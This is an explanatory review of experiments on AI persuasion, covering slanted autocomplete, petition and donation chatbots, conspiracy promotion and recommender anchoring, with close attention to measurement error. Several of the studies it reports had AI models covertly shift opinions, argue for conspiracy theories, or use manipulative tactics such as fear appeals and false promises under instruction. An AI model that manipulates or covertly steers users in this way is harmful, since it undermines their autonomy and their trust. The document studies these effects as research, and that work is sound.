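Roughly 30 per cent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggestions. The shift among them is less certain than the main result because acceptance wasn't randomly assigned, so people who rejected every suggestion may have been different from the start. The comparison would understate the influence on them if they rejected the suggestions because they disliked testing, and overstate it if they did so because they already had good arguments for testing.

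The second experiment partly addresses this problem by recording the attitudes of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote anything. Each participant then wrote about one of four randomly assigned topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier position towards the one the suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't move.

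The researchers warned one group of these participants about the bias before the writing task and told another group about it immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, told Dolan that this surprised the team because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. According to Science News, the team tested a disclaimer modelled on the chatbot notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and people remained just as open to influence.

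Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the shift. People may have adjusted their survey answers to fit what they had written. They may have inferred their opinions from their own essays, as self-perception theory predicts. Or the AI's arguments may have been easier to recall when they answered the survey. In that case, the shift might disappear once people remembered other arguments. The experiments can't rule this out because they measured only short-term effects.

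### Why people can't report their own influence

Asking people whether an AI changed their minds is the easiest way to measure its influence, but it would have given the wrong answer in the autocomplete experiments. Most participants rejected the idea that the assistant had affected their thinking or their arguments, even though random assignment showed that it had shifted the group's opinions.

To answer such a question correctly, a person would have to compare what she thinks now with what she would think if she had never used the AI. Nobody can observe that alternative, so at best she can compare her present view with the one she remembers having before, and people are bad at remembering their earlier views.

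In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students how much control students should have over the university curriculum. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own position, and many changed their minds. The researchers asked some of them to recall their original opinion, and their answers resembled the new one. George Goethals and Richard Reckman found the same in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), after discussions that changed high-school students' views on busing for racial integration. The students remembered their old views as much closer to their new ones than they had been.

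This kind of forgetting hides influence. A woman who now supports testing and believes she always did can honestly tell a researcher that the writing assistant had no effect on her, even if it changed her mind.

People can also report influence that didn't happen. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that a more positive view of a message doesn't necessarily mean a changed attitude, so high ratings for persuasiveness are weak evidence of persuasion. In Talk2AI, trust in language models was among the strongest predictors of how much participants said the AI had changed their views, and Carrillo and colleagues conclude that trusting people are more susceptible. But trusting people may also be quicker to credit an AI with a change they made for other reasons or didn't make at all, so the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title.

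Questions about awareness are still useful for showing whether people could notice influence and resist it. Jakesch and colleagues asked these questions at the end of their 2023 experiment on writing assistants, after measuring attitudes separately, to compare the actual effect with what people noticed.

### Answers that please the researcher

Even a direct rating can be wrong. A control group corrects for errors that affect both groups equally, such as a tendency to give more moderate answers the second time, but not for errors that the AI conversation produces.

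The best-known example is the *demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and change their answers to match. Someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for electoral reform, and then sees the same question about it again, can easily guess the purpose of the study, while a participant in the control group gets no such hint.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured how much participants change their responses to match what they think researchers expect, known as a demand effect. They told some participants that the researchers expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. The gap between the two groups' responses gives a range within which an ordinary demand effect should fall. Across 11 standard tasks, the range averaged 0.13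 standard deviations. When the researchers asked participants to do them a favour by answering higher or lower, responses moved several times as far.

Political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even less evidence of demand effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants the hypothesis didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected didn't produce consistent demand effects.

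If ratings in an AI persuasion study had a standard deviation of 25 on a 0–100 scale, a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 3 points, a third of the 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues found with British adults. That error would be serious but couldn't explain the whole result. The comparison is rough because the economists' tasks didn't include a conversation, and people may want to be agreeable to a chatbot but not to a form. A persuasion study could run the same test by telling half its participants that the researchers expect the chatbot to succeed and the other half that they expect it to fail.

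Demand effects are a poor explanation of the autocomplete results. Participants who want to please the researchers have to know which way to shift their opinion, and most people in those experiments didn't notice that the suggestions favoured one side. The unrelated survey questions made the purpose harder to guess. Jakesch and colleagues took a similar precaution by not asking their main question straight after the writing task.

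### Other errors and how to test for them

Asking twice can create pressure to be consistent. A woman who has just put her support at 30 may feel foolish saying 60 ten minutes later, so her second rating may understate how much she has changed. Researchers can test for this by randomly skipping the first rating for some participants. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (2021), Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston compared such designs in six studies and found that asking beforehand generally gave the same results with much better precision. Researchers can also collect the first rating weeks in advance, as in the second autocomplete experiment, so that people are less likely to remember the number they gave. Neither method removes the pressure on people to agree with an essay they have just written, which could have exaggerated the autocomplete effect.

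Some people have no opinion until a survey asks for one. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third gave an opinion on it (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). Among 707 political issues there must be many that a typical participant has never considered. If her first rating is a guess and her second repeats what the chatbot said, the chatbot has changed her answer but not a settled view. Researchers can offer a "don't know" option, or ask the same question twice before the AI conversation and look separately at people who gave stable answers. A follow-up a month later also helps, since an answer made up on the spot is unlikely to last that long.

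Some insincere answers come from people who click through a survey without reading it. If one participant in ten answers at random in both groups, a true effect of 10 points becomes a measured effect of 9. The Talk2AI researchers flagged participants who sent the same text three or more times, and their quality checks left 770 of the 814 people who finished all four conversations. In a study with a control group, screening people before random assignment is safer. If researchers remove people for how they behaved in the conversation, they may lose those whom the chatbot bored or irritated, and the groups are no longer comparable.

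Some respondents give answers they don't believe, for example to support their party. One remedy is to pay for accuracy. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber offered small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. Much of the gap had therefore come from party loyalty rather than different beliefs.

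The same method would be useful when a chatbot has made a false claim. If someone repeats the claim even though a wrong answer will cost her money, she probably believes it. But payment works only for questions whose answers researchers can check. They can pay people to be right about the number of coalition governments in Germany, but not about whether Britain should change its voting system. Payment may also encourage people to look up the answer or guess what the researchers think is correct. As Tsakas's insurance example showed, a bet reveals a belief accurately only if money is worth the same to the person whichever answer is true.

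A final error occurs when the conversation changes how people interpret the rating scale. Suppose a man who favours a modest carbon tax rates his support for climate action at 80. A chatbot then tells him about activists who want to ban private cars, and he lowers his rating to 60. His opinion about the tax is the same, but he now has a different idea of what 100 means. A control group doesn't remove this error because only the treatment group heard about the activists.

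Psychologists sometimes deal with changes in how people use a scale by asking them, after the conversation, to rate their former position on the scale as they now understand it. That relies on the kind of memory that Bem and McConnell found unreliable. It is better to ask participants to rate an invented person with a fixed set of views, both before and after. If a participant puts the invented person at 70 before the conversation and at 50 afterwards, their use of the scale has changed. When a questionnaire has several questions about one trait, researchers can also test whether the answers relate to the trait in the same way each time. The Talk2AI team did so for trust in AI and enjoyment of difficult thinking, but couldn't for conviction, which they measured with a single question.

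### How far to trust a change score

Researchers who want to know *which* people an AI influenced have to rely on individual change scores. Each score contains the random error from both the before and after ratings, while the subtraction removes most of what the two ratings have in common. A change score can therefore be unreliable even when both ratings are reliable.

Suppose the ratings before and after a conversation have the same spread and a reliability of 0.85 each, which would be good for a survey question. Suppose also that they correlate at 0.75. If each rating has a variance of 1, then 0.15 of it is random error, and the change score contains both errors, or 0.30. The total variance of the change score is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.50. Only the remaining 0.20 reflects real differences in how much people changed. The standard formula gives the same answer:

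reliability of change = (0.85 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.75) / (2 − 2 × 0.75) = (1.70 − 1.50) / (2 − 1.50) = 0.40

Random error accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in change scores. When scores on the original scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the random error in a change score has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Nearly a third of people whose opinions hadn't moved would appear to have changed by 14 points or more in either direction.

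In this worked example, random error alone would typically move an answer by about 9 points. In the Talk2AI results, answers typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next. The reliability of the Talk2AI questions may be different, but a 10-point movement by one participant is not good evidence that an AI changed her mind.

Noise in individual ratings may also explain why one attempt to make models more persuasive failed. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made no significant difference to persuasion. If they judged each conversation by how far one participant's rating moved, many of the selected conversations would have ranked highly by chance. They had more success with a separate model that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict belief change and choose the most promising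 reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models. A model that learns from all the conversations can average out some of the noise.

Group averages are much more accurate than individual change scores because random errors push some people's scores up and others' down, and so nearly cancel in a large group. With 1,000 people in each group and the figures above, the standard error of the difference between average changes is about 0.8 points, so an effect of 9 points would be easy to detect. The reliability of change scores can even be zero when the average is accurate. If a chatbot raised everyone's support by exactly 10 points, all the variation in change scores would be noise, but the average would still be close to 10.

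Researchers can also compare averages for smaller groups, provided they define the groups before the conversation. Some people with low first ratings gave a low number by chance, so the group's second ratings will tend to rise even without persuasion. The ratings of initial opponents in the control group rise in the same way, so subtracting their average removes this effect. Without that subtraction, a chatbot would seem especially good at persuading opponents even if it had no effect on anyone.

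Averaging doesn't remove errors that push everyone in the same direction. If each person in the treatment group adds 3 points to please the researchers, the estimated effect will be 3 points too high whether the study has 100 participants or 76,977.

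## Experiments that record both opinions and actions

Researchers have to record opinions and actions in the same experiment to find out whether a chatbot changes one or both. Few studies of AI persuasion did this before 2026. Recent experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change both, but it is much less clear whether opinion ratings can predict which conversations will lead to action.

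### Real petitions, donations and clicks

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026 and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant got one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. About a fifth of the participants were in the control group.

The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and by 19.7 points in 2026. In 2025, participants also received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those in the treatment group gave 8p more on average. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the increase was 12p, or only about 4 per cent of their bonus.

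Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen, at 3p per click for up to 100 clicks. The treatment group made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p. This is the weakest of the results, because it was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. At the end, people could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The treatment group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the original organisation.

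These results are good evidence that the conversations changed what people did, but not that the chatbot's arguments were responsible. The control group had to decide whether to sign a petition that nobody had discussed with them. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore come from parts of the conversation other than the arguments, such as explaining the petition or asking for a signature. A control group that talked to a chatbot about the petition in neutral terms would show how much the persuasion added.

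In 2026, the researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 people for each. One strategy gave facts about the issue. Others helped participants plan when and how to sign, drew out increasingly specific promises, or asked them to imagine regretting that they hadn't acted. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and promises (20.6).

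Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. In 2025, similar prompts had raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points respectively).

### Are the two effects really uncorrelated?

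Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. They calculated each chatbot version's effect on support and its effect on signing, then checked whether versions with a large effect on one also had a large effect on the other. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in 2025 (five models, each with three kinds of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in 2026.

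Each data point in this calculation is a version of the chatbot, so thousands of participants produce only 15 points in one experiment and eight in the other. A standard approximation shows how uncertain that makes the result. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n data points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an approximate 95 per cent interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the 2025 experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the 2026 one. Pooling the two narrows it only to between −0.37 and 0.51. The data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one.

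Random error also pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one effect × reliability of the other)

In 2025, each version of the chatbot had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could easily be wrong by 2 points. If half the variation in signing effects and a fifth of the variation in support effects were random error, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two effects would appear as about 0.38 (0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8)).

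Noise is a smaller problem in the 2026 experiment. The researchers' test for differences between the eight strategies on signing gave a value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Roughly 70 per cent of the variation was therefore real, and correcting for the rest would raise the correlation of 0.18 only slightly. However, eight strategies are very few, and their effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of each other. The correlation would probably have been higher if the researchers had included some strategies that changed neither attitudes nor behaviour.

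The experiments show that the best approach for changing attitudes need not be the best for producing action, but they don't show that the two effects are unrelated. In the 2026 study, giving facts about the issue produced a signing rate about 4 percentage points below the average of the other seven strategies, and the standard error of that difference is at most 1.7 points. A campaign that chose its chatbot's strategy by attitude ratings could have picked the one that was worst at getting signatures, although even that strategy raised signing by 16 points.

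The researchers also asked people how much they had learned. In 2025, the chatbot versions that people said taught them more had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87, with an approximate interval of 0.64 to 0.96) but not on signing (−0.15, with an interval of −0.62 to 0.39). These intervals don't overlap. The 2026 correlations were almost identical, but with only eight strategies their intervals do overlap. Learning and support may be linked partly because people rated both after the same conversation, and someone who enjoyed it may rate everything more highly.

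### Different people may change in different ways

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation for the mismatch. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on attitudes occurred mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing mainly among those who had. Supporters have less room to raise their ratings, but the researchers' check indicated that this didn't explain the pattern.

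Suppose 50 opponents rate a petition at 2 out of 7 and 50 supporters rate it at 6. One chatbot moves every opponent from 2 to 4, which raises average support by one point, but the opponents still have doubts and none of them signs. Another chatbot changes no ratings but gets 15 supporters to sign by showing them how little time it takes. Researchers who measured only ratings would conclude that the first chatbot was powerful and the second useless, while those who counted only signatures would conclude the opposite.

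This fits the rule for acting described earlier if supporters start close to the point where they would act and opponents start far from it. The researchers compare the two processes to persuasion and mobilisation in political campaigns, which try to win over doubters and separately try to get their supporters to vote. A study that measures only attitudes could miss an AI system that is very good at mobilising people who already agree with it.

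### Policies, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured beliefs and actions on three subjects, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal for two groups, but told it to use manipulative tactics with one and not to deceive the other. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

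To measure belief, the researchers recorded whether people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards switched sides. For everyone else, they recorded whether the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Each subject also had one action that cost money and one that did not, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser.

The percentages below come from the counts in the study's appendix.

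| | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** switched sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Strengthened belief | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Agreed to sign petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| **Investment:** switched funds | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Strengthened belief | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Invested bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| **Health:** switched supplements | 55 | 41 | 46 |
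| Strengthened belief | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Asked for an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

For public policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs and raised petition signing more than the cards did, but donations did not differ significantly. (The paper's main text lists an effect on "flipped behaviour" here, but the appendix shows that this was the belief measure.) For investments, the AI changed beliefs and the use of the bonus, but not requests for an adviser. For health, neither action changed significantly, although the manipulative version made more people switch supplements. The other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

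Beliefs and actions seem to diverge in all three subjects, partly because of how the researchers designed the actions.

Each participant saw a petition that matched their final opinion, for or against the policy. The researchers then counted signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had argued for. An AI that changed people's opinions would therefore gain signatures for its side even if it didn't make anyone more willing to sign a petition they agreed with. Suppose half the participants on each side sign their petition. If the AI raises the share who agree with it from 70 to 80 per cent, the share of all participants who sign for its side rises from 35 to 40 per cent.

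The appendix allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If everyone who started neutral or on the AI's side stayed there, about 69 per cent of the card group and 77 per cent of the group with the manipulative AI ended up on the side being argued for. At the card group's rate of signing, that difference alone would account for about 4 of the 7 points by which the AI raised signing. The petition result is evidence of influence, but much of it may reflect the change in belief already measured.

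The health result has the opposite problem, because the purchase measure couldn't detect the kind of change that the belief measure recorded. Participants could pay for a trial of whichever supplement they had chosen. A man who switched from a slow sleeping tablet to a fast one and bought it counted as one buyer, just as he would have if he had kept and bought his first choice. The purchase measure was also imprecise, because only about one person in ten paid for a trial. The 95 per cent interval for the manipulative AI runs from 13 per cent lower odds of buying to 53 per cent higher odds. The study therefore doesn't show that people changed their beliefs about supplements and then failed to act on them.

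The bonus in the investment task also went into whatever mix of funds the participant chose. A participant who ignored the AI's advice but became more confident in her own plan would count as an investor. Her decision to invest is evidence of her confidence, and only indirectly of whether the AI persuaded her to follow its advice.

Differences between countries are another reason not to treat one measure as a substitute for the other. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British or American participants to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions. These comparisons include people who only read the cards, so the differences may reflect different habits of giving, signing and answering surveys more than different responses to AI.

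### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations with more manipulative language had more influence. They used a language model to search the conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. When told to manipulate, Gemini used these tactics more than three times as often in the policy conversations, but the results did not change significantly.

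People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations with disparagement of another group or attempts to cast doubt on sources such as the news media. None of the tactics that occurred often enough to analyse was significantly associated with actions.

This doesn't show that guilt fails as a tactic. The researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions but did not control when it used each tactic. If it used guilt when someone was resisting, guilt would appear in unsuccessful conversations even if it helped a little. Errors in detecting tactics would also hide weak associations. The detector was right on 95 per cent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include borderline ones.

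The randomised comparison between the two sets of instructions is more trustworthy, and it found some differences outside public policy. The manipulative instructions strengthened more beliefs about investments (49 per cent against 42) and made more people switch supplements (55 per cent against 41). A regulator couldn't conclude from this study that manipulative instructions are harmless in practice, or that counting manipulative phrases is a good way to predict how many people a model will influence.

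### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. In an experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

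The researchers' last experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, added a measure of public expression. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. A panel of AI models rated whether each post supported the theory, and the researchers checked these ratings against human judgements.

Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) changed beliefs strongly in both directions. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and usually argued against them. When the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on posts as arguing for it. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 points. After an AI argued for one, that share rose by 8.8 points with Claude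 and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and hardly changed with Gemini.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading false stories can damage their reputation. That is plausible, but the experiment had no neutral control group, so another explanation is possible. The researchers cite earlier work in which an unrelated conversation hardly changed people's beliefs, but that doesn't show whether it would change their willingness to post. Suppose that writing a post and then discussing the theory made people about 8 points less willing to support it publicly, whatever the AI argued. The AI's own effects would then be roughly 16 points in each direction, with no asymmetry.

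Even among people whose beliefs didn't move towards the AI's position, the AI affected posts more when it argued against a theory than when it argued for it. Those people may have learned that the theory was embarrassing to share, or they may have become more cautious simply from thinking about it again.

People in the experiment whose beliefs changed more also tended to change their posts more. The correlation between the two changes was 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. The true relationship is probably stronger, because individual change scores are noisy. If both changes were measured with a reliability of 0.6, for example, an observed correlation of 0.41 would imply a true correlation of 0.68.

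The posts were never published, for ethical reasons, so they are closer to stated intentions than to behaviour. Costello and colleagues argue that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, because that would have affected beliefs and posts equally. This is only partly convincing, because a participant might be willing to move a private slider towards a conspiracy theory but reluctant to tell a researcher that she would spread it. Still, the same embarrassment would probably affect her on a real social network.

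### AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group discussed a neutral subject.

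The AI raised donations by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for the canvassers. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and donors in its group gave more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because the petition experiments had suggested that this kind of information prompts action better than general facts about an issue.

In a separate experiment with canvassers from the same firm, the researchers measured attitudes to government policies. The AI changed them by about 13 points and the canvassers by about 7. The AI also did better at raising donations, so the attitude results alone would have correctly predicted the better fundraiser. This qualifies the conclusion of the petition experiments. Attitude ratings may be good enough to tell a much stronger persuader from a weaker one, but too crude to rank prompts with similar effects.

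The size of the AI's lead depends on the setting. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, but here they had to type each message, with copying and pasting disabled. In one of the attitude experiments, the researchers limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, and its advantage over expert debaters disappeared. They didn't repeat that test for donations.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and their earlier conversation partner no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave. The charity still had the money from the first round, so a single action can matter even if the state of mind behind it lasts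 only a few minutes.

### What older research found about attitudes and actions

In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and what they later did. Because this figure compares people, the correlation between persuasion strategies' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour could still be near zero. In the example of the 50 opponents and 50 supporters, attitudes predicted behaviour well because only supporters signed, but the chatbot that changed more attitudes got fewer signatures.

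Experiments bear more directly on the question of AI influence. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 of them. On average, the treatments raised people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.36. *The Impact of Changing Attitudes, Norms, and Self-Efficacy on Health-Related Intentions and Behavior* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2016) reviewed experiments on health. Treatments that changed attitudes also changed behaviour, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations.

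These reviews support the common assumption that changing people's minds tends to change their behaviour, though to a lesser extent. They can't show that the change of mind caused the change in behaviour, because a treatment such as a course on healthy eating may also teach skills, provide reminders or create social pressure. The reviewers also selected experiments in which attitudes or intentions had clearly changed, so they would have missed treatments that affected behaviour directly without changing attitudes, as some of the petition chatbots may have done.

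The 2026 petition experiment had the opposite pattern, with a larger effect on signing than on support. One likely reason is that participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, while still at their screens. Exercising or eating differently takes repeated effort over weeks, and people have many chances to forget or give up.

Daniel O'Keefe's 2013 review, *The Relative Persuasiveness of Different Message Types Does Not Vary as a Function of the Persuasive Outcome Assessed*, examined a question the petition experiments raise, whether attitudes can be used to compare messages. It drew on 29 meta-analyses and 2,062 effect sizes, and found that the advantage of one type of message over another was, on average, similar whether researchers had measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is much more evidence than a comparison of 15 chatbot versions, and it is a good reason not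 to dismiss attitude studies as evidence about action. But an average over hundreds of messages can hide many cases in which the ranking is reversed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a later paper by O'Keefe, on using attitudes and intentions to test messages in advance, as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match.

### The limits of recorded actions

The actions in these experiments were small, which limits their advantage over ratings as evidence. The donations came out of bonuses of £4 or less, and signing a petition took little effort. Money from a researcher is also easier to give away than wages. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren found that people shared far less with a stranger when they had earned the money. Results for a £1 bonus are therefore weak evidence about a monthly donation from someone's salary, and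 even weaker evidence about a decision to refuse a vaccine.

As in the opinion surveys, participants in the petition experiments were paid for their attention, in this case about £12 an hour. If only one in 50 people invited to chat about a petition outside a survey did so, and they responded like the paid participants, an effect of 19.7 points would shrink to 0.4 points across everyone invited. The researchers suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle for political campaigns than choosing the right technique.

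Some of the actions weren't real, because Akbulut and colleagues invented the non-profit organisations, funds and supplements in their study. They told participants the truth at the end. This protected people from harm and let the researchers test manipulation that would have been unethical with real medicines. But a participant who had never heard of an organisation may have been less willing to give to it, or may have suspected that it didn't exist. Either reaction would lower donations in every group and make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by using real petitions and charities, but this meant they tested only causes that they were willing to help.

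People can also act to please a researcher. Someone who hears a chatbot urge her to sign a petition, and then sees the petition in the same survey, may think signing is part of the task. The study of demand effects by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, described earlier, included actions such as giving money away and doing a dull task. Its average range of 0.13 standard deviations would amount to at most 6.5 points on a yes-or-no measure such as signing. That is about half of the 12.8-point effect in the 2025 petition experiment and about a third of the 19.7-point effect in 2026. As with the ratings, the comparison is rough.

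Participants are somewhat less likely to act only to please a researcher when the action has consequences for them. Moving a slider has none, while signing a real petition meant agreeing to receive emails from a campaign group. Researchers could reduce the pressure further by separating the request from the conversation, for example by having the charity write to participants a week later without mentioning the study. Fewer people would reply, so the experiment would need more participants, but a signature at that point would be much harder to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

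## Tests of whether preferences have changed

A signature or a donation records what someone did on one occasion, while a preference lasts longer. A preference is also harder to track than a factual belief because, like an attitude, it cannot be checked against a correct answer. If a man comes to prefer documentaries to thrillers, for example, there is no correct ranking to compare with his.

### Four reasons for a different choice

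Suppose a man who mostly watched thrillers starts using a film recommender, and three months later he mostly watches documentaries. He may have new *information*. The recommender may have shown him, for example, that his favourite director also makes documentaries. The *menu* may have changed, with the home screen now offering eight documentaries and two thrillers instead of the reverse. He may have a *habit* of playing the first film in the row, which is now usually a documentary. Or his *taste* may have changed, meaning that he enjoys documentaries more than he did and would pick them from any list.

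These causes can influence each other. For example, a man who plays documentaries out of habit may learn to enjoy them. The distinction still matters, because a company can restore the old menu overnight without being able to restore people's old tastes.

Changes in what people buy online are ambiguous in the same way. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, list three ways recommendations could help shoppers: showing them products they value more, making the site easier to navigate, or giving them more product information. Any of these could change what a shopper buys without changing her taste.

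### Ratings after a false recommendation

Researchers can test for influence on preferences by showing people a false prediction of what they will like. People's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) tested whether a recommender's predicted rating has this effect.

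In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a television comedy they hadn't seen before. Most of them also saw a star rating, supposedly a recommender's prediction of how much they would like it. The researchers had chosen the number at random, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. People who saw the high number before watching rated the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low number rated it 2.78. People who saw no number gave it 3.22.

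Other participants saw the number only after the episode, when it could no longer change how much they had enjoyed watching it, and it made nearly as much difference (3.43 against 2.88). The recommendation therefore seems to have affected how people rated their experience more than the experience itself. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the experience itself.

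When the researchers described the recommender as still in early development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, so people weren't simply copying any number they saw.

In another experiment, a real recommender learned the tastes of 61 people from their ratings of 50 jokes, then showed them its predicted ratings for 40 more. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of these predictions by up to 1.5 stars. For every star they added, people's own ratings rose by an average of 0.35 stars. Across individuals, the correlation between the alteration and the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

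This also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a prediction is one star too high and the user's rating moves 0.35 stars towards it, the company will measure an error of 0.65 stars. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tried to remove the bias from such ratings afterwards and found this "very problematic", probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. An influence study should therefore hide the prediction when collecting ratings.

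### Putting a price on a preference

People may answer more seriously when asked what they would pay for something than when asked for a star rating. In a common method, a participant names the most she would pay for a film, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is at or below her figure, she has to buy the film at that price. Overstating her figure could make her pay more than the film is worth to her, and understating it could make her miss the film at a price she would have accepted.

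Adomavicius and colleagues measured willingness to pay for songs in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). The three experiments had 169 student participants in total, according to the researchers' summary, reposted by Low (2018) in *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences*. In one experiment, participants saw random ratings and could skip listening to the songs. Each extra star raised the price they named by 12 to 17 per cent. In a later experiment, participants had to hear a 30-second sample of every song before pricing it, and each extra star still raised the price by 8 to 12 per cent.

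Existing tastes mattered more than the false ratings. The appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* includes the system's actual prediction for each song, which roughly measures what the student already liked. In the experiment with compulsory listening, a one-star difference in that prediction was associated with a price difference four to six times as large as that for a one-star difference in the false rating, depending on the statistical model.

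The false star ratings may have changed the students' beliefs about how much they would enjoy the songs, rather than their taste in music. The students thought the ratings were based on their own past preferences, and they had heard only 30 seconds of each song, so a high rating could reasonably have persuaded them that the rest of the song was better or that they would come to like it more. This explanation fits the joke experiment less well, because participants had already read the whole joke. But in that experiment the displayed number and the answer used the same scale, which makes simple anchoring more likely.

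All these experiments measured immediate effects. A researcher could ask for the ratings or prices again a week later without showing the stars. If the gap had closed, the recommendation had changed people's answers but probably not their preferences.

### The same menu before and after

Researchers can offer people the same choices twice to rule out a change in the available options as the reason their behaviour changed. Suppose participants choose between a thriller and a documentary in each of 20 pairs, with a trailer and summary for each film. A random half then use the recommender for a month, and everyone chooses from the same pairs again, with the same trailers and summaries. If the share of documentaries rises more among the recommender's users than in the control group, a change in the available options can't be the reason.

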